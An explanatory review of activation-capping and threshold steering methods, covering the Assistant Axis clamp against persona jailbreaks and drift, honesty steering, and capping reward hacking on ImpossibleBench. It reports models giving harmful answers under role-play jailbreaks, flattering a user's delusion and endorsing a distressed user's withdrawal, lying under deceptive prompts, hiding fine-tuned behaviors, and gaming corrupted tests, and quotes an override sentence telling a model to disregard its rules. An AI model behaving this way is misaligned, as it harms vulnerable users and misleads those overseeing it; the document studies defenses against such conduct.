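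COBRAS moves a hidden state in small steps toward examples of the desired behavior and away from examples of the undesired one, then restores the original norm. Its developers fitted it to TruthfulQA on Llama-3.1-8B and tested the steered model on unrelated tasks. Accuracy fell from 48.7% to 0.6% on the math problems in GSM8K and from 61.6% to 44.4% on MMLU, even though every edited state had its original norm.

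Adding a gate prevented the loss. The gate compares each prompt with the examples used to fit the method and weakens or switches off steering when the prompt is unlike them. With it, the model scored 49.5% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU, about the same as without steering. The model kept its math ability because the gate left the hidden states for math problems alone. The gate also made the gain on TruthfulQA smaller. The combined score for truthful and informative answers was 43.0% without steering, 67.6% with ungated steering, and 63.6% with the gate.

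## Can clamping one direction reduce harmful answers without costing ability?

A clamp changes a hidden state only when its projection on a chosen direction crosses a threshold, so in principle it can leave answers to math problems unchanged and still act when a conversation goes wrong. Lu and colleagues clamped a direction called the Assistant Axis in two chat models. Harmful answers to one kind of jailbreak fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four ability tests held up. The fall in harmful answers is too large to be due to chance. The evidence on ability is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose their settings using the same four tests and because the clamp probably acts on ordinary answers quite often.

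### From 275 roles to one direction

A language model learns to imitate many kinds of speakers from its training text, and later training makes one character, a helpful assistant, the default. To find what separates this default from other characters inside the model, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. The models then answered questions that let them show the role but didn't tell them to. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 3, for playing the role fully without mentioning being an AI.

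The researchers averaged the hidden states over each role's answers to get one vector per role. To get the axis v, they subtracted the mean of the role vectors from the mean hidden state when the model answers as itself, then scaled the difference to length 1. They computed a separate axis at each layer.

Lu's team also found a similar direction with a second method, which takes the direction along which the role vectors vary most. In all three models, this direction has characters like engineer, analyst and reviewer at one end and bohemian, hermit and bard at the other. Its cosine with the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer. The team recommends the mean difference because the second method can fail. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default assistant did not land at either end of the direction it found.

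One direction captures only part of a model's character. It takes 4 dimensions in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The researchers doubt that a straight line can represent everything about the assistant, some of which may be in the weights and never show up as a direction.

Additive steering showed that the axis affects behavior. When steered away from the assistant end, the models more often took on the roles they were given. Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life, including a birthplace and years of experience, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities. When steered to the extreme, Llama and Gemma answered plain questions in mystical, theatrical prose.

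The axis may form before chat training. In the base version of Gemma, the three main directions of variation among roles match those of the chat model with cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. But the base model was processing answers that the chat model had written, so some of that agreement must come from the shared text. Better evidence comes from a steering experiment, in which pushing base models along the chat model's axis made them complete "My job is to" with more supportive and professional occupations, such as therapist or consultant, and fewer religious ones.

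*Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction from 40 neutral prompts that a user could plausibly send to either an assistant or a character such as Poppy, a talking dog. It then uses this direction to measure how far steering along other directions moves a model between the assistant and the characters.

### Persona drift

Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default character over a conversation, which appears as a falling projection on the axis. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had a second AI model play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user so that the result would not depend on one model's habits.

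The models mostly stayed within their usual range during coding and writing conversations. By the end of therapy-like and philosophical conversations, the projection was much lower in all three models and with all three simulated users. Projections tended to be low when the user pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, disclosed emotional vulnerability, or asked for a particular authorial voice. They tended to be high when the user asked for checklists, edits or technical explanations.

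The data suggest that "drift" is a quick response to the latest user message rather than a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only 10% of the change from the previous answer. A conversation can still move a model far along the axis, because each message builds on the ones before it.

The tested models had no system prompt in these conversations, but companies usually deploy chat models with one, and text alone may do much to keep a model in character. *ContextEcho* (2026) measured drift in long agentic coding sessions, using a judge's scores of the models' answers instead of their hidden states. Across 23 models from 10 organizations, some drifted substantially, mainly in tone and in how they presented themselves. This drift complicates the finding that coding keeps models in character, at least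 for sessions much longer than 15 turns. Adding a single anchoring text largely restored the intended manner, which makes such text a simple alternative to capping that needs no access to hidden states.

### How the clamp works

Activation capping puts a floor under the projection on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Suppose the threshold τ is 5 and a hidden state has a projection of 2. The difference is −3, and the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3. Subtracting −3v adds 3v, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 6, the difference is 1, the minimum is 0, and the hidden state doesn't change.

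The arithmetic works only if v has length 1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states this condition. If v had length 2, adding 3v would raise the projection by 12 instead of 3, because the length would be counted twice (3 × 2 × 2).

Setting a minimum for the hidden state's component along v changes the norm, just as setting a maximum does, so the next RMSNorm scales the other components differently. For example, if v = (1, 0) and the clamp raises (2, 4) to (5, 4), the second entry is 0.88 after RMSNorm instead of 1.26.

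The clamp also erases differences between projections below the floor, while preserving those above it. With a floor of 5, states with projections of 1 and 4 both end up at 5, so the projection passed to later layers no longer indicates which state was further from the assistant.

A floor on the projection, like the ceiling, depends on the norm, so it can raise a short state but leave unchanged a longer one that points the same way. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) avoids this by putting the floor on the concept score. The paper uses a direction that represents coherent English, and sets the floor by comparing the model's hidden states when it describes a concept with those when it acts the concept out.

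### Choosing the threshold and the layers

To learn which projections are normal, Lu and colleagues collected 912,000 answers in which the models acted either as the default assistant or as someone else. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections. The 25th percentile worked best for reducing harmful answers while preserving ability. They note that this is also roughly the average projection for the default assistant's answers, so the clamp keeps the model from falling below the assistant's typical value.

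If the assistant's ordinary answers spread evenly around their average, a floor at that average will raise about half of them. Anthropic, which supported the research through its fellows program, describes capping as a light intervention that acts only when a model leaves its normal range and leaves most behavior unchanged. That description would suit a floor near the bottom of the assistant's range better than one in the middle. Most of the increases should be small, since most of these answers fall only slightly below the floor. But the clamp acts on single tokens, whose projections vary more than whole-answer averages, so it may change many tokens even in an answer with a high average.

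It is also unclear which end the percentiles are counted from. The axis points from the average role to the default assistant, so the assistant's average must lie further along it than the average role's. Because the collection is full of answers given in character, the assistant's average would probably be well above the 25th percentile, counting from the bottom. In a later comparison, the researchers also call the 1st percentile "stricter" than the 25th, which makes sense for a floor only if they count down from the assistant end. About three quarters of the collection would then fall below the floor. However, the collection also contains answers written to display 240 character traits, such as calm or theatrical ones, which could have shifted the percentiles, so the researchers may still be counting up from the bottom as usual. Lu's team does not report how many tokens the clamp changes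 in everyday requests, which would settle the question.

The best settings clamped a block of adjacent later layers in each model, layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Clamping only one layer was not enough to produce useful effects.

Clamping a block of layers may work better than clamping one because later layers can undo part of the correction. Suppose a clamp raises a projection from 2 to 5. The residual stream carries that change forward, and the next layer adds its own update. If the conversation is pushing the model toward another character, that update may lower the projection to 4, and a second clamp would then raise it back to 5. Lu's team did not test this explanation.

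The researchers applied the clamp at every token, including the first. In many models, the first token's hidden state is enormous and nearly constant, and attention relies on it. If its projection on the axis were far below the floor, the clamp would change that state greatly. The ability scores suggest that nothing disastrous happened in these two models, but the first token is worth checking when trying the method on another model.

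### Fewer harmful answers

The main safety test used jailbreaks that instruct a model to play someone who would gladly help with a harmful request. Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 pairs of a role and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. A judge model classified whether each answer was harmful and agreed with a human reader on 91.6% of 200 samples.

Without steering, the three models gave harmful answers to these prompts 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. When the same questions were asked without the role, they did so 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The role caused nearly all of the harmful answers, so this test favors a method that works against roles.

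Capping cut the jailbreak success rate by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. Gemma was included in the mapping and steering experiments but not in the capping results. The reduction is relative, so a 60% cut from a rate between 65.3% and 88.5% would still leave 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working, many times the rate for the plain questions. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as "roughly 50%", which would leave 33% to 44%.

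Chance can't explain a difference this large, because with 1,100 prompts the sampling error on a single rate is at most about 3 percentage points. The direction also seems to matter. Harmful answers fell less in both models when the researchers clamped along the main direction of variation among roles, which is similar but not identical to the Assistant Axis. A clamp along a random direction, with lifts of the same size, would be a stricter control.

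In the related experiment with additive steering toward the assistant, some models refused slightly more often, but in most cases the model still engaged with the topic and gave a harmless answer. For example, when asked in character about disrupting businesses, Llama suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead of property damage. This is more useful than a refusal for users with a legitimate interest in a sensitive subject, but the model may also answer a slightly different question without telling them.

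These results don't show how well capping would work against jailbreaks that don't depend on the model adopting a character, such as requests in code or repeated arguments that gradually lead a model to comply while it remains an assistant. An attacker who knew about the clamp could look for prompts that produce harmful answers while keeping the projection high.

### Long conversations

In four case studies of conversations that went wrong over many turns, Lu and colleagues replayed the user's messages to the same model with the clamp on.

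In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to play a broker who deals in inside information. The projection dropped immediately, and Qwen gave unethical advice. The projection recovered without a clamp as the user asked for ordinary explanations, and by the end Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. With the clamp, Qwen still accepted the role, but from the start it declined the unethical requests or offered legal alternatives.

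Another simulated user came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience with Qwen. Qwen hedged at first, but as the user pushed back, its projection fell and it began to endorse the theory. It kept doing so after the user mentioned that their family was worried. The capped model stayed measured about AI consciousness and encouraged healthier behavior. Lu's team says the problem in the original conversation was that the model flattered the user's beliefs, and doesn't treat flat denial of AI experience as the right answer.

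The other two cases involve users in distress. One user told Qwen about a traumatic experience and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen promised to be there forever, supported the withdrawal and missed what may have been an allusion to suicide. With the clamp, Qwen still offered comfort but also suggested contact with other people.

In the fourth case, a distressed user grew attached to Llama. It was cautious at first, later presented the relationship as special, and finally failed to recognize an emergency and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. The capped version recognized the messages as signs of serious distress and gently encouraged the user to connect with other people. The researchers claim only that the original reply was clearly wrong, not that the capped version's replies were the best way to handle such a situation.

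These cases show what a successful intervention looks like, but they are little evidence of how often it succeeds. The researchers picked conversations that had already gone badly, and because a model's answers vary from run to run, some of the failures might have disappeared in a second run without the clamp. The right comparison would be several unclamped replays of each conversation. The replay also kept the user's messages fixed. A real person who got a calmer answer on turn five would probably write something different on turn six, and might calm down or push harder.

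### Did ability survive?

Lu and colleagues measured ability with four benchmarks:

| Test | What it measures | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that the clamp might weaken the skills it tests. At the best settings, performance held up in both models, and some settings slightly raised a score. This is a good result compared with the methods that cut math accuracy to nearly zero, and it rules out a collapse on these four kinds of task.

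It is much weaker evidence that the model loses no ability at all. The team tried many combinations of threshold, position and number of layers, and compared them by plotting the reduction in harmful answers against the combined change on the four benchmarks. They then reported the chosen setting's results on those same jailbreaks and benchmarks. They describe no problems held back for a final check, apart from the case studies, which test harm and not ability.

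Choosing the best-scoring setting this way makes it look better than it is. At each position in the network, four thresholds and three widths gave 12 combinations. Suppose each combination actually lowers accuracy by one point, and chance moves each measured score up or down by about a point. If those errors were independent, the best of the 12 would show an average gain of about 0.6 points. Similar settings tend to have similar errors, so selection probably inflates the score less than in this example, but it still inflates it. The small improvements on some benchmarks are what one would expect from luck alone.

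The samples are also too small to reveal a loss of a point or two. If a model gets 85% of the IFEval problems right, the sampling error is about 3 points either way. Comparing the two versions problem by problem would reduce this error, because both answer the same problems. Software can also shift scores by about this much. When the team switched to a faster program for running the models, scores on various evaluations were 2% to 3% worse.

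The selection problem hardly affects the safety result, because a 60% drop in harmful answers is too large to come from a few points of luck. The same luck could make a small loss of ability look like a gain.

A fair comparison with additive steering is also missing. Anthropic says it invented the clamp because constantly pushing a model toward the assistant persona also reduces jailbreaks but risks hurting the model's abilities. That is plausible, given what constant addition did in other experiments. But the published ability scores are only for the clamp, so they don't show how much more ability it preserves than a constant push that prevents the same number of harmful answers.

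The four benchmarks do not measure over-refusal, long tasks or the quality of open conversation. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering one behavior measurably changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, so four scores are unlikely to catch every change. Lu's team suggests having judge models compare steered and unsteered answers side by side. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) includes this kind of check in its work on honesty and compassion.

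### Creative writing and role-play

If the clamp reduces any ability, creative writing is a likely one. A user who asks for a rougher, more ironic voice is asking the model to sound less like an assistant, and Lu and colleagues found that such requests are associated with low projections. This seems to be why Gemma drifted somewhat in writing conversations. The clamp raises a low projection whether it comes from a poem in an odd voice that the user requested or from a model encouraging a delusion.

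The steering experiments gave similar results. Pushing the base version of Llama toward the assistant end made it describe itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports a similar pattern, found with a different tool. The researchers steered a model along a direction that is most active where an assistant's reply begins. GPT-5 described the answers steered away from this direction as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" and the answers steered toward it as clear and neutral.

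Both experiments pushed every hidden state, whereas the clamp leaves high projections alone, so its effect on style should be milder. The clamp also doesn't eliminate role-play, since the clamped Qwen still accepted the role of the broker. Writing conversations mostly stayed within the normal range in Qwen and Llama, the two models that received the clamp. A test of creative writing would ask for stories, villains' dialogue and imitations of particular styles, and have readers compare clamped and unclamped outputs without knowing which was which. Until someone does this, the claim that clamping preserves ability covers only instructions, knowledge, math and emotional understanding.

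### Is distance from the assistant harmful in itself?

The clamp acts when the projection is low, so its value depends on how well low projections predict harmful answers. Lu and colleagues measured this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they gave the model one of the 275 roles and one of 10 unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. In the second, they asked a harmful question, trying 440 of these after each opening. They then compared the projection in the first turn with the rate of harmful answers in the second.

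The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15% to 27% (the correlation squared) of the variation in how dangerous the openings were. Most of the variation came from something else, such as the particular role.

The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. A clamp on this axis moves both toward the assistant end by similar amounts, which is unnecessary for the angel. The clamp would also do nothing to a malicious character already near the assistant end.

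Openings near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while distant ones sometimes did. The clamp can work even though distance is a poor measure of harm, because it moves the model into a region where harmful answers are rare. The drawback is that it also moves characters who were doing no harm. Lu's team likewise interprets distance as making harmful traits possible but not certain.

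A direction that separated harmful characters from harmless ones might allow a narrower clamp. This clamp would not affect the angel character and could impair fiction less. It might also miss the distressed-user cases, where the drifting model was warm and supportive, unlike a villain. The broad axis catches those cases because the model had stopped behaving like an assistant, regardless of what character it had taken on.

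### Use since publication

Other researchers have started using the clamp. For example, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies floors and ceilings to a model's reasoning tokens at a single layer. But no independent group has published a replication of the original jailbreak and benchmark experiment on Qwen and Llama, or an attempt on a much larger model.

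Lu and colleagues acknowledge several gaps in the models they tested. All had between 27 and 70 billion parameters, none was a frontier model, and none reasoned before answering (the researchers switched reasoning off in Qwen). All were also dense models, which use every weight for every token, while many newer models send each token through only a few experts. Repeating the work on other models would require mapping the roles and setting the thresholds again for each one.

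Whether the results carry over to Anthropic's Claude models is also unknown. In *Coherence, Not Conformity*, the blogger houseofsolance calls extending them to Claude an inference and quotes a supervisor of the research, who wrote on X that Claude seems to have a much richer default persona. A richer persona might resist drift better, but it might also be harder to hold in place with one direction, or lose more when clamped.

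Lu et al. (2026), *Assistant Axis*, has a public demonstration on the interpretability website Neuronpedia that shows the default and capped versions of Llama 3.3 70B side by side. No company has publicly reported using activation capping in a product, and the researchers list production use as an open challenge. A company that runs its own model could keep the clamp on for every user, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave the clamp out or reverse its sign to push the model away from the assistant persona.

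## Does clamping also work against dishonesty and reward hacking?

Edits that act only past a threshold have also reduced lying and cheating in the few models that researchers have tried. How much ability the model loses depends largely on where hidden states from ordinary text fall relative to the threshold. If most of them fall short of it, the edit rarely changes them. In Llama 3.3 70B, they fell close to the threshold of an honesty edit or past it, and the edit, though meant to preserve ability, reduced it slightly more than adding a fixed vector did.

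### Two rules for an honesty boundary

Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios for *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* to find a direction for honesty and the point along it where dishonesty begins. In each scenario, a system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made earlier, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. Each scenario has two versions, which differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect.

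The researchers averaged the hidden states over each answer and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, give the direction v, and its constant term gives a boundary m. An answer counts as honest if the projection of its averaged hidden state on v is above m.

Both of their rules leave a hidden state alone if its projection ρ = ⟨h, v⟩ is at least m. Below the boundary, target-projection steering moves the state to a fixed target s:

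y = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror-projection steering instead reflects the state across the boundary:

y = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

The reflection is exact when α = 1 and overshoots when α is larger. The target s is the mean of the honest answers' projections plus α times their standard deviation. The comparison method is additive steering with a fixed vector.

The table applies these rules to three toy states, with v = (1, 0), a boundary of 2 and a target of 5. It also includes the plain floor used in activation capping.

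| Rule | From (1, 4) | From (1.9, 4) | From (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | (4, 4) | (4.9, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Floor at 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Target of 5 | (5, 4) | (5, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Mirror, α = 1 | (3, 4) | (2.1, 4) | (3, 4) |

A floor moves a state only as far as the boundary, but the two new rules move it past. The target rule creates a jump at the boundary, because it moves a state at 1.9 to 5 but leaves a state just above 2 where it is. The mirror rule creates no jump, because its correction shrinks to zero at the boundary. However, it reverses the order of the states it edits, so the edited state that started furthest on the dishonest side ends up furthest on the honest side.

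The settings that worked best were much stronger than these. For honesty, the mirror rule used α = 4, which moves a state from 1 unit below the boundary to 7 units above it. The target rule used α = 36, which puts the target 36 standard deviations beyond the average honest answer. The standard deviation comes from averages over whole answers, and single tokens vary more, so this is less extreme than it sounds. Even so, both rules do more than return a state to the normal honest range.

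### Honesty under a deceptive prompt

The first test used 112 new scenarios with the instruction to deflect. A judge model scored honesty and coherence from 0 to 100. The researchers edited one layer in each model, layer 26 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 32 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B.

| Instruction and edit | Llama honesty | Llama coherence | Qwen honesty | Qwen coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful, no edit | 93 | 95 | 94 | 95 |
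| Deflect, no edit | 24 | 94 | 31 | 94 |
| Deflect, fixed vector | 75 | 89 | 80 | 93 |
| Deflect, target rule | 77 | 87 | 66 | 92 |
| Deflect, mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 54 | 93 |

All three edits recovered much of the lost honesty, but none recovered all of it. On Qwen, the fixed vector did clearly better than either selective rule, so the gain in honesty doesn't depend on acting only below a boundary. The selective rules may still have an advantage because they leave hidden states above the boundary unchanged.

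Much of the effect came from editing the prompt. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the tokens the model generated, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 with the fixed vector and 42 with either selective rule. They suggest editing the prompt's hidden states weakens the deceptive instruction before the model starts to answer. A company that applied the edit only to generated text would get a much weaker defense.

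### Does the honesty direction transfer?

The same direction and settings also worked in situations they were not built for. One was MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes, to distinguish lying from being wrong. Another was Among Us, a game in which two impostors lie to the other players, called crewmates. The researchers steered only the impostors and counted how often the crewmates won.

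AuditBench contains models that other researchers fine-tuned to have a hidden behavior and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to find the behavior, and one of its tools lets it question a steered copy of the model. For the last test, Herbster's team fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, a kind of narrow training that can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics.

| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | No steering | Target rule | Mirror rule |
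|---|---|---|---|
| MASK, honest answers | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us, games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench, hidden behaviors found | 42–44% | 83–91% | 83–91% |
| MASK after harmful fine-tuning | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Misaligned answers after harmful fine-tuning | 40.7% | 24.2% | 20.8% |

(The AuditBench range covers both rules and two groups of models.)

The gains on MASK are large, but a fixed vector reached 77.1%, a score between those of the two selective rules. The gains were largest when the model had to lie about known facts or facts in the prompt, and smaller for statistics.

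Some of the rise to 95% in Among Us could come from impostors playing badly, because at this same setting the target rule lowered Llama's score on MMLU, the exam-question benchmark, by 16 points. That drop conflicts with the researchers' claim that the two selective rules caused no measurable loss of ability. They had left out the fixed vector so that any change in wins would reflect honesty, not worse play. The mirror rule lowered the MMLU score by only about 3 points, so its 80% is better evidence that honesty made the impostors lose.

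On AuditBench, an investigator using the original benchmark's honesty tool found 35% to 39% of the hidden behaviors, slightly fewer than an investigator with no steering. Herbster's team credits both its rules and its new training scenarios for the improvement. The team did not test the new direction with a fixed vector on AuditBench, so the direction alone might explain most of the gain.

The fine-tuning experiment shows that a direction found in a healthy model can still work after the model's weights change, which is useful for auditing. With steering, the damaged model scored 79.4% on MASK and the healthy model scored 81.2%, compared with 56.3% for the healthy model without steering in that experiment. The edit seems to push both models to about the same level of honesty, whatever the fine-tuning did, although the researchers describe the result as restoring honesty. It removed only about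 half of the broader misbehavior, perhaps because giving harmful advice doesn't require lying.

The MASK result was similar on Qwen3.6-27B, where honest answers rose from 63.2% to 78.4% with the target rule, 76.0% with the mirror rule and 78.8% with the fixed vector. Crewmates also won more often against steered impostors. The researchers did not run AuditBench or the harmful fine-tuning on Qwen because they had the fine-tuned models only for Llama.

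### When ordinary text falls below the boundary

The steered Llama's main failure was on ordinary questions. The table gives its MMLU accuracy at the chosen settings and results for a second direction, which the researchers built to make dismissive answers compassionate.

| Edit on Llama | MMLU, honesty direction | MMLU, compassion direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Fixed vector | about 69% | about 75% |
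| Target rule | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror rule | 78.9% | 82.1% |

On Llama, tokens from neutral prompts project near or below the honesty boundary, so the edit treats exam questions as if they were lies. The classifier learned to separate honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake, and its training examples did not determine which side of the boundary a chemistry question would fall on.

How much harm this does depends on the shape of the rule. The toy state (1.9, 4) lies just below the boundary. The target rule moves it by 3.1, as if it were deeply dishonest, while the mirror rule moves it by 0.2, or by 0.8 at α = 4. If many ordinary tokens lie slightly below the boundary, the target rule makes large edits to a large share of harmless text.

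Qwen did not have this problem. Under honesty steering, the target rule changed its MMLU score by about 0.6 points. Herbster's team takes this as a sign that the failure comes from the position of Llama's boundary and not from the rule itself. That is probably right, but a user can't know in advance whether their model will behave like Llama or like Qwen.

A third direction, against toxic answers, shows that when the boundary is in a good place, the selective rules can reduce toxicity nearly as much as a fixed vector while harming ordinary answers far less. With a system prompt that told Llama to insult people, the fixed vector raised its non-toxicity score from 19.6 to 85.0, and the target and mirror rules raised it to 83.1 and 79.0. A judge also compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, where a 50% preference rate for the steered answers would mean no loss. The rate was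 only 6% for the fixed vector, at the same strength but a slightly later layer. For the target and mirror rules, it stayed between 44% and 53% at every strength tested.

### Repetition over long conversations

An edit that looks harmless in a single answer can do damage over a longer conversation. Herbster and colleagues had a second copy of the model play the user in 20 five-turn conversations about concealed mistakes and 40 ten-turn conversations in which the user was distressed. They measured repetition by counting sentences that closely resembled one from an earlier turn, and runs of four words or tokens that the model had already used.

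All three edits kept the model honest or compassionate throughout. The fixed vector caused the most repetition, the target rule less, and the mirror rule the least. Repetition rises in any long conversation as earlier text accumulates, and in the honesty conversations the model steered with the mirror rule repeated itself about as much as the unsteered honest model did.

Single answers also became more repetitive with the fixed compassion vector. The share of repeated four-token runs within an answer rose from about 4% to 18% by turn 9, and coherence fell over the ten turns. In the honesty conversations, the share stayed below 5% for every edit. A constant push may favor the same phrases at every turn, which the model then copies from its own earlier answers, but nobody has tested this explanation.

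### Capping reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flawed test instead of doing the task. In October 2026, Meek, Cox and colleagues used the clamp against it in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They tested Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems with deliberately corrupted tests. A test file might require two different outputs for the same input, so the model can pass only by cheating, for instance by writing a function that counts its calls and returns a different answer the second time. They checked the model's coding ability on the original problems, which have working tests.

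A judge model labeled sentences in the model's reasoning that headed toward a hack and sentences that rejected one. The researchers computed a direction for each kind of sentence, relative to the rest of the same run, and subtracted the rejection direction from the hacking direction. They capped the hidden state's projection onto the resulting direction at layer 35, on reasoning tokens only.

They chose a cap because the projection tends to spike before a hack, and a cap removes the spikes. The projection's highest value over the last stretch of reasoning predicted a cheating edit better than its average did.

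Meek's team also tried two other directions. They trained the first to make sentences that commit to a hack less likely and sentences that refuse one more likely. The second comes from runs whose prompt listed rules against hacking, and it points toward reasoning that cites those rules. The researchers used a floor for the second direction because they wanted to add something that was missing. The table shows some of the settings, with 60 runs in each cell.

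| Edit | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Hacking direction, cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Hacking direction, subtract 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Trained direction, cap at −8 | 2% | 75% | 63% |
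| Trained direction, add 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Rule-citing direction, floor at 16.5 | 10% | 58% | 73% |
| Rule-citing direction, add 8 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Rules in the prompt, no steering | 2% | 78% | 77% |

Capping clearly reduced cheating, but plain addition worked at least as well in this test. The floor on the rule-citing direction was the weakest edit, and adding that direction worked much better. Meek and colleagues favor the cap because it makes smaller changes, affects fewer tokens and limits how far the model can move along the direction. Those are good reasons to expect fewer side effects, but the scores don't show that the cap had fewer.

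The ability check is too coarse to reliably detect a loss of five or even ten points. It used only 30 problems, each attempted twice, and with 60 runs a solve rate of 75% has a 90% confidence interval from 65% to 83%. The apparent gain to 82% is equally uncertain, since the same edit gave 77% and 72% at neighboring strengths.

Steering away from the hacking direction also steers the model toward finishing, because reasoning that turns down a hack often comes just before the model gives up and submits. Some of the drop in cheating could therefore come from the model giving up sooner. Solve rates on the original problems stayed steady, which suggests this effect isn't large, though the evidence is limited to 60 runs.

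The simplest method, a page of rules in the prompt, worked as well as most of the edits. Meek's team argues that prompts are fragile, and showed that adding one sentence can undo most of the benefit. The sentence, presented as coming from the task's owner, instructed the model to treat passing the tests as its only goal and disregard any rule against this. But the team didn't test the steered models with the same sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that steering is less fragile.

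The directions partly carried over to other tasks. On 309 written requests that invite a model to game the grading, the model did so 42% of the time without steering and 28% of the time after the researchers subtracted 24 units of the hacking direction. In coding, 6 units had been enough. A retrained direction cut the rate to 6%, but the share of degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. The researchers had to retune the strengths and thresholds for the new kind of text, and they set aside 91 of their 400 examples to do so.

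They also had the model write stories in which a character would lose something by answering a question truthfully, such as whether a stereo was broken before it was mailed. Without steering, the character lied in 33% of 120 stories. The rate rose to 56% with strong steering toward hacking and fell only to 27% with equally strong steering away from it. The direction therefore overlaps with dishonesty, but capping it would probably do little to make a model more truthful in general. All of these results come from one model.

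### A floor on coherent English

A clamp can also support another edit to hidden states. Kutsyk and Zieliński (*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, July 2026) wanted fine-tuned models to describe habits they had picked up in training. One such model switched to French whenever a rare string appeared in the prompt. They trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that pulls hidden states toward the direction of the habit while the model answers questions about itself. If the pull is too strong, the model may start speaking French instead of mentioning that it sometimes does.

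To prevent this, they added a penalty during training whenever the concept score for coherent English fell below a threshold:

penalty = max(τ − cos(h, s), 0)

At each layer, τ was set halfway between the highest value for answers in French and the lowest value for English answers that described the habit. The two groups' ranges did not overlap at any layer, but the second group had only 18 answers.

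When the pull toward the habit was strong, 30.6% of answers described the habit in clear English with the floor, compared with 1.4% without the floor. Only 12 of the 500 answers without the floor were in French, so the floor must also have helped in some way other than preventing answers in French. At five times its usual weight, the floor crowded out the signal the adapter was meant to bring out.

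This floor shapes the weights during training, so the finished model runs without a clamp. The researchers also tried adding the habit's direction at run time, with a floor on the projection. The best of the 162 settings they searched produced a clear report on 8% of prompts, compared with 89% for the trained adapter. This test covered only the French habit, but it suggests that a floor's success in training is weak evidence that the same floor would work as a run-time edit.

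### A learned safe region

All the clamps so far use a flat boundary, where whether a state is acceptable depends on one number, its projection, and every correction points the same way. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a curved boundary learned from examples. Its method, also called BarrierSteer, uses four small neural networks that each take a hidden state at layer 20 and return a score, which is positive if the state looks safe. A smooth version of the minimum combines the four scores into one, b(h).

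If b(h) is negative, the method changes the step that the hidden state took since the previous token. It looks for the step u closest to the original one that satisfies

⟨∇b(h), u⟩ ≥ −αb(h)

The gradient ∇b(h) is the direction in which the score rises fastest from state h, so the correction differs from state to state. Since b(h) is negative, the right-hand side is positive, and the new step has to raise the score. If b(h) = −2 and α = 0.01, the required increase is about 0.02. An exact formula gives the new step in 2.4 milliseconds per edited token. An earlier method that searched for a safe state iteratively took at least 140 milliseconds.

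The researchers trained the networks on answers to prompts from nine kinds of jailbreak. They tested them on other harmful requests, using the same nine kinds and an adaptive attack that searches for prompts that work against the defended model. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model declined. Each cell gives the rate without BarrierSteer, then with it.

| Model | Nine jailbreaks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU | GSM8K |
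|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% | 71.9% → 71.9% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
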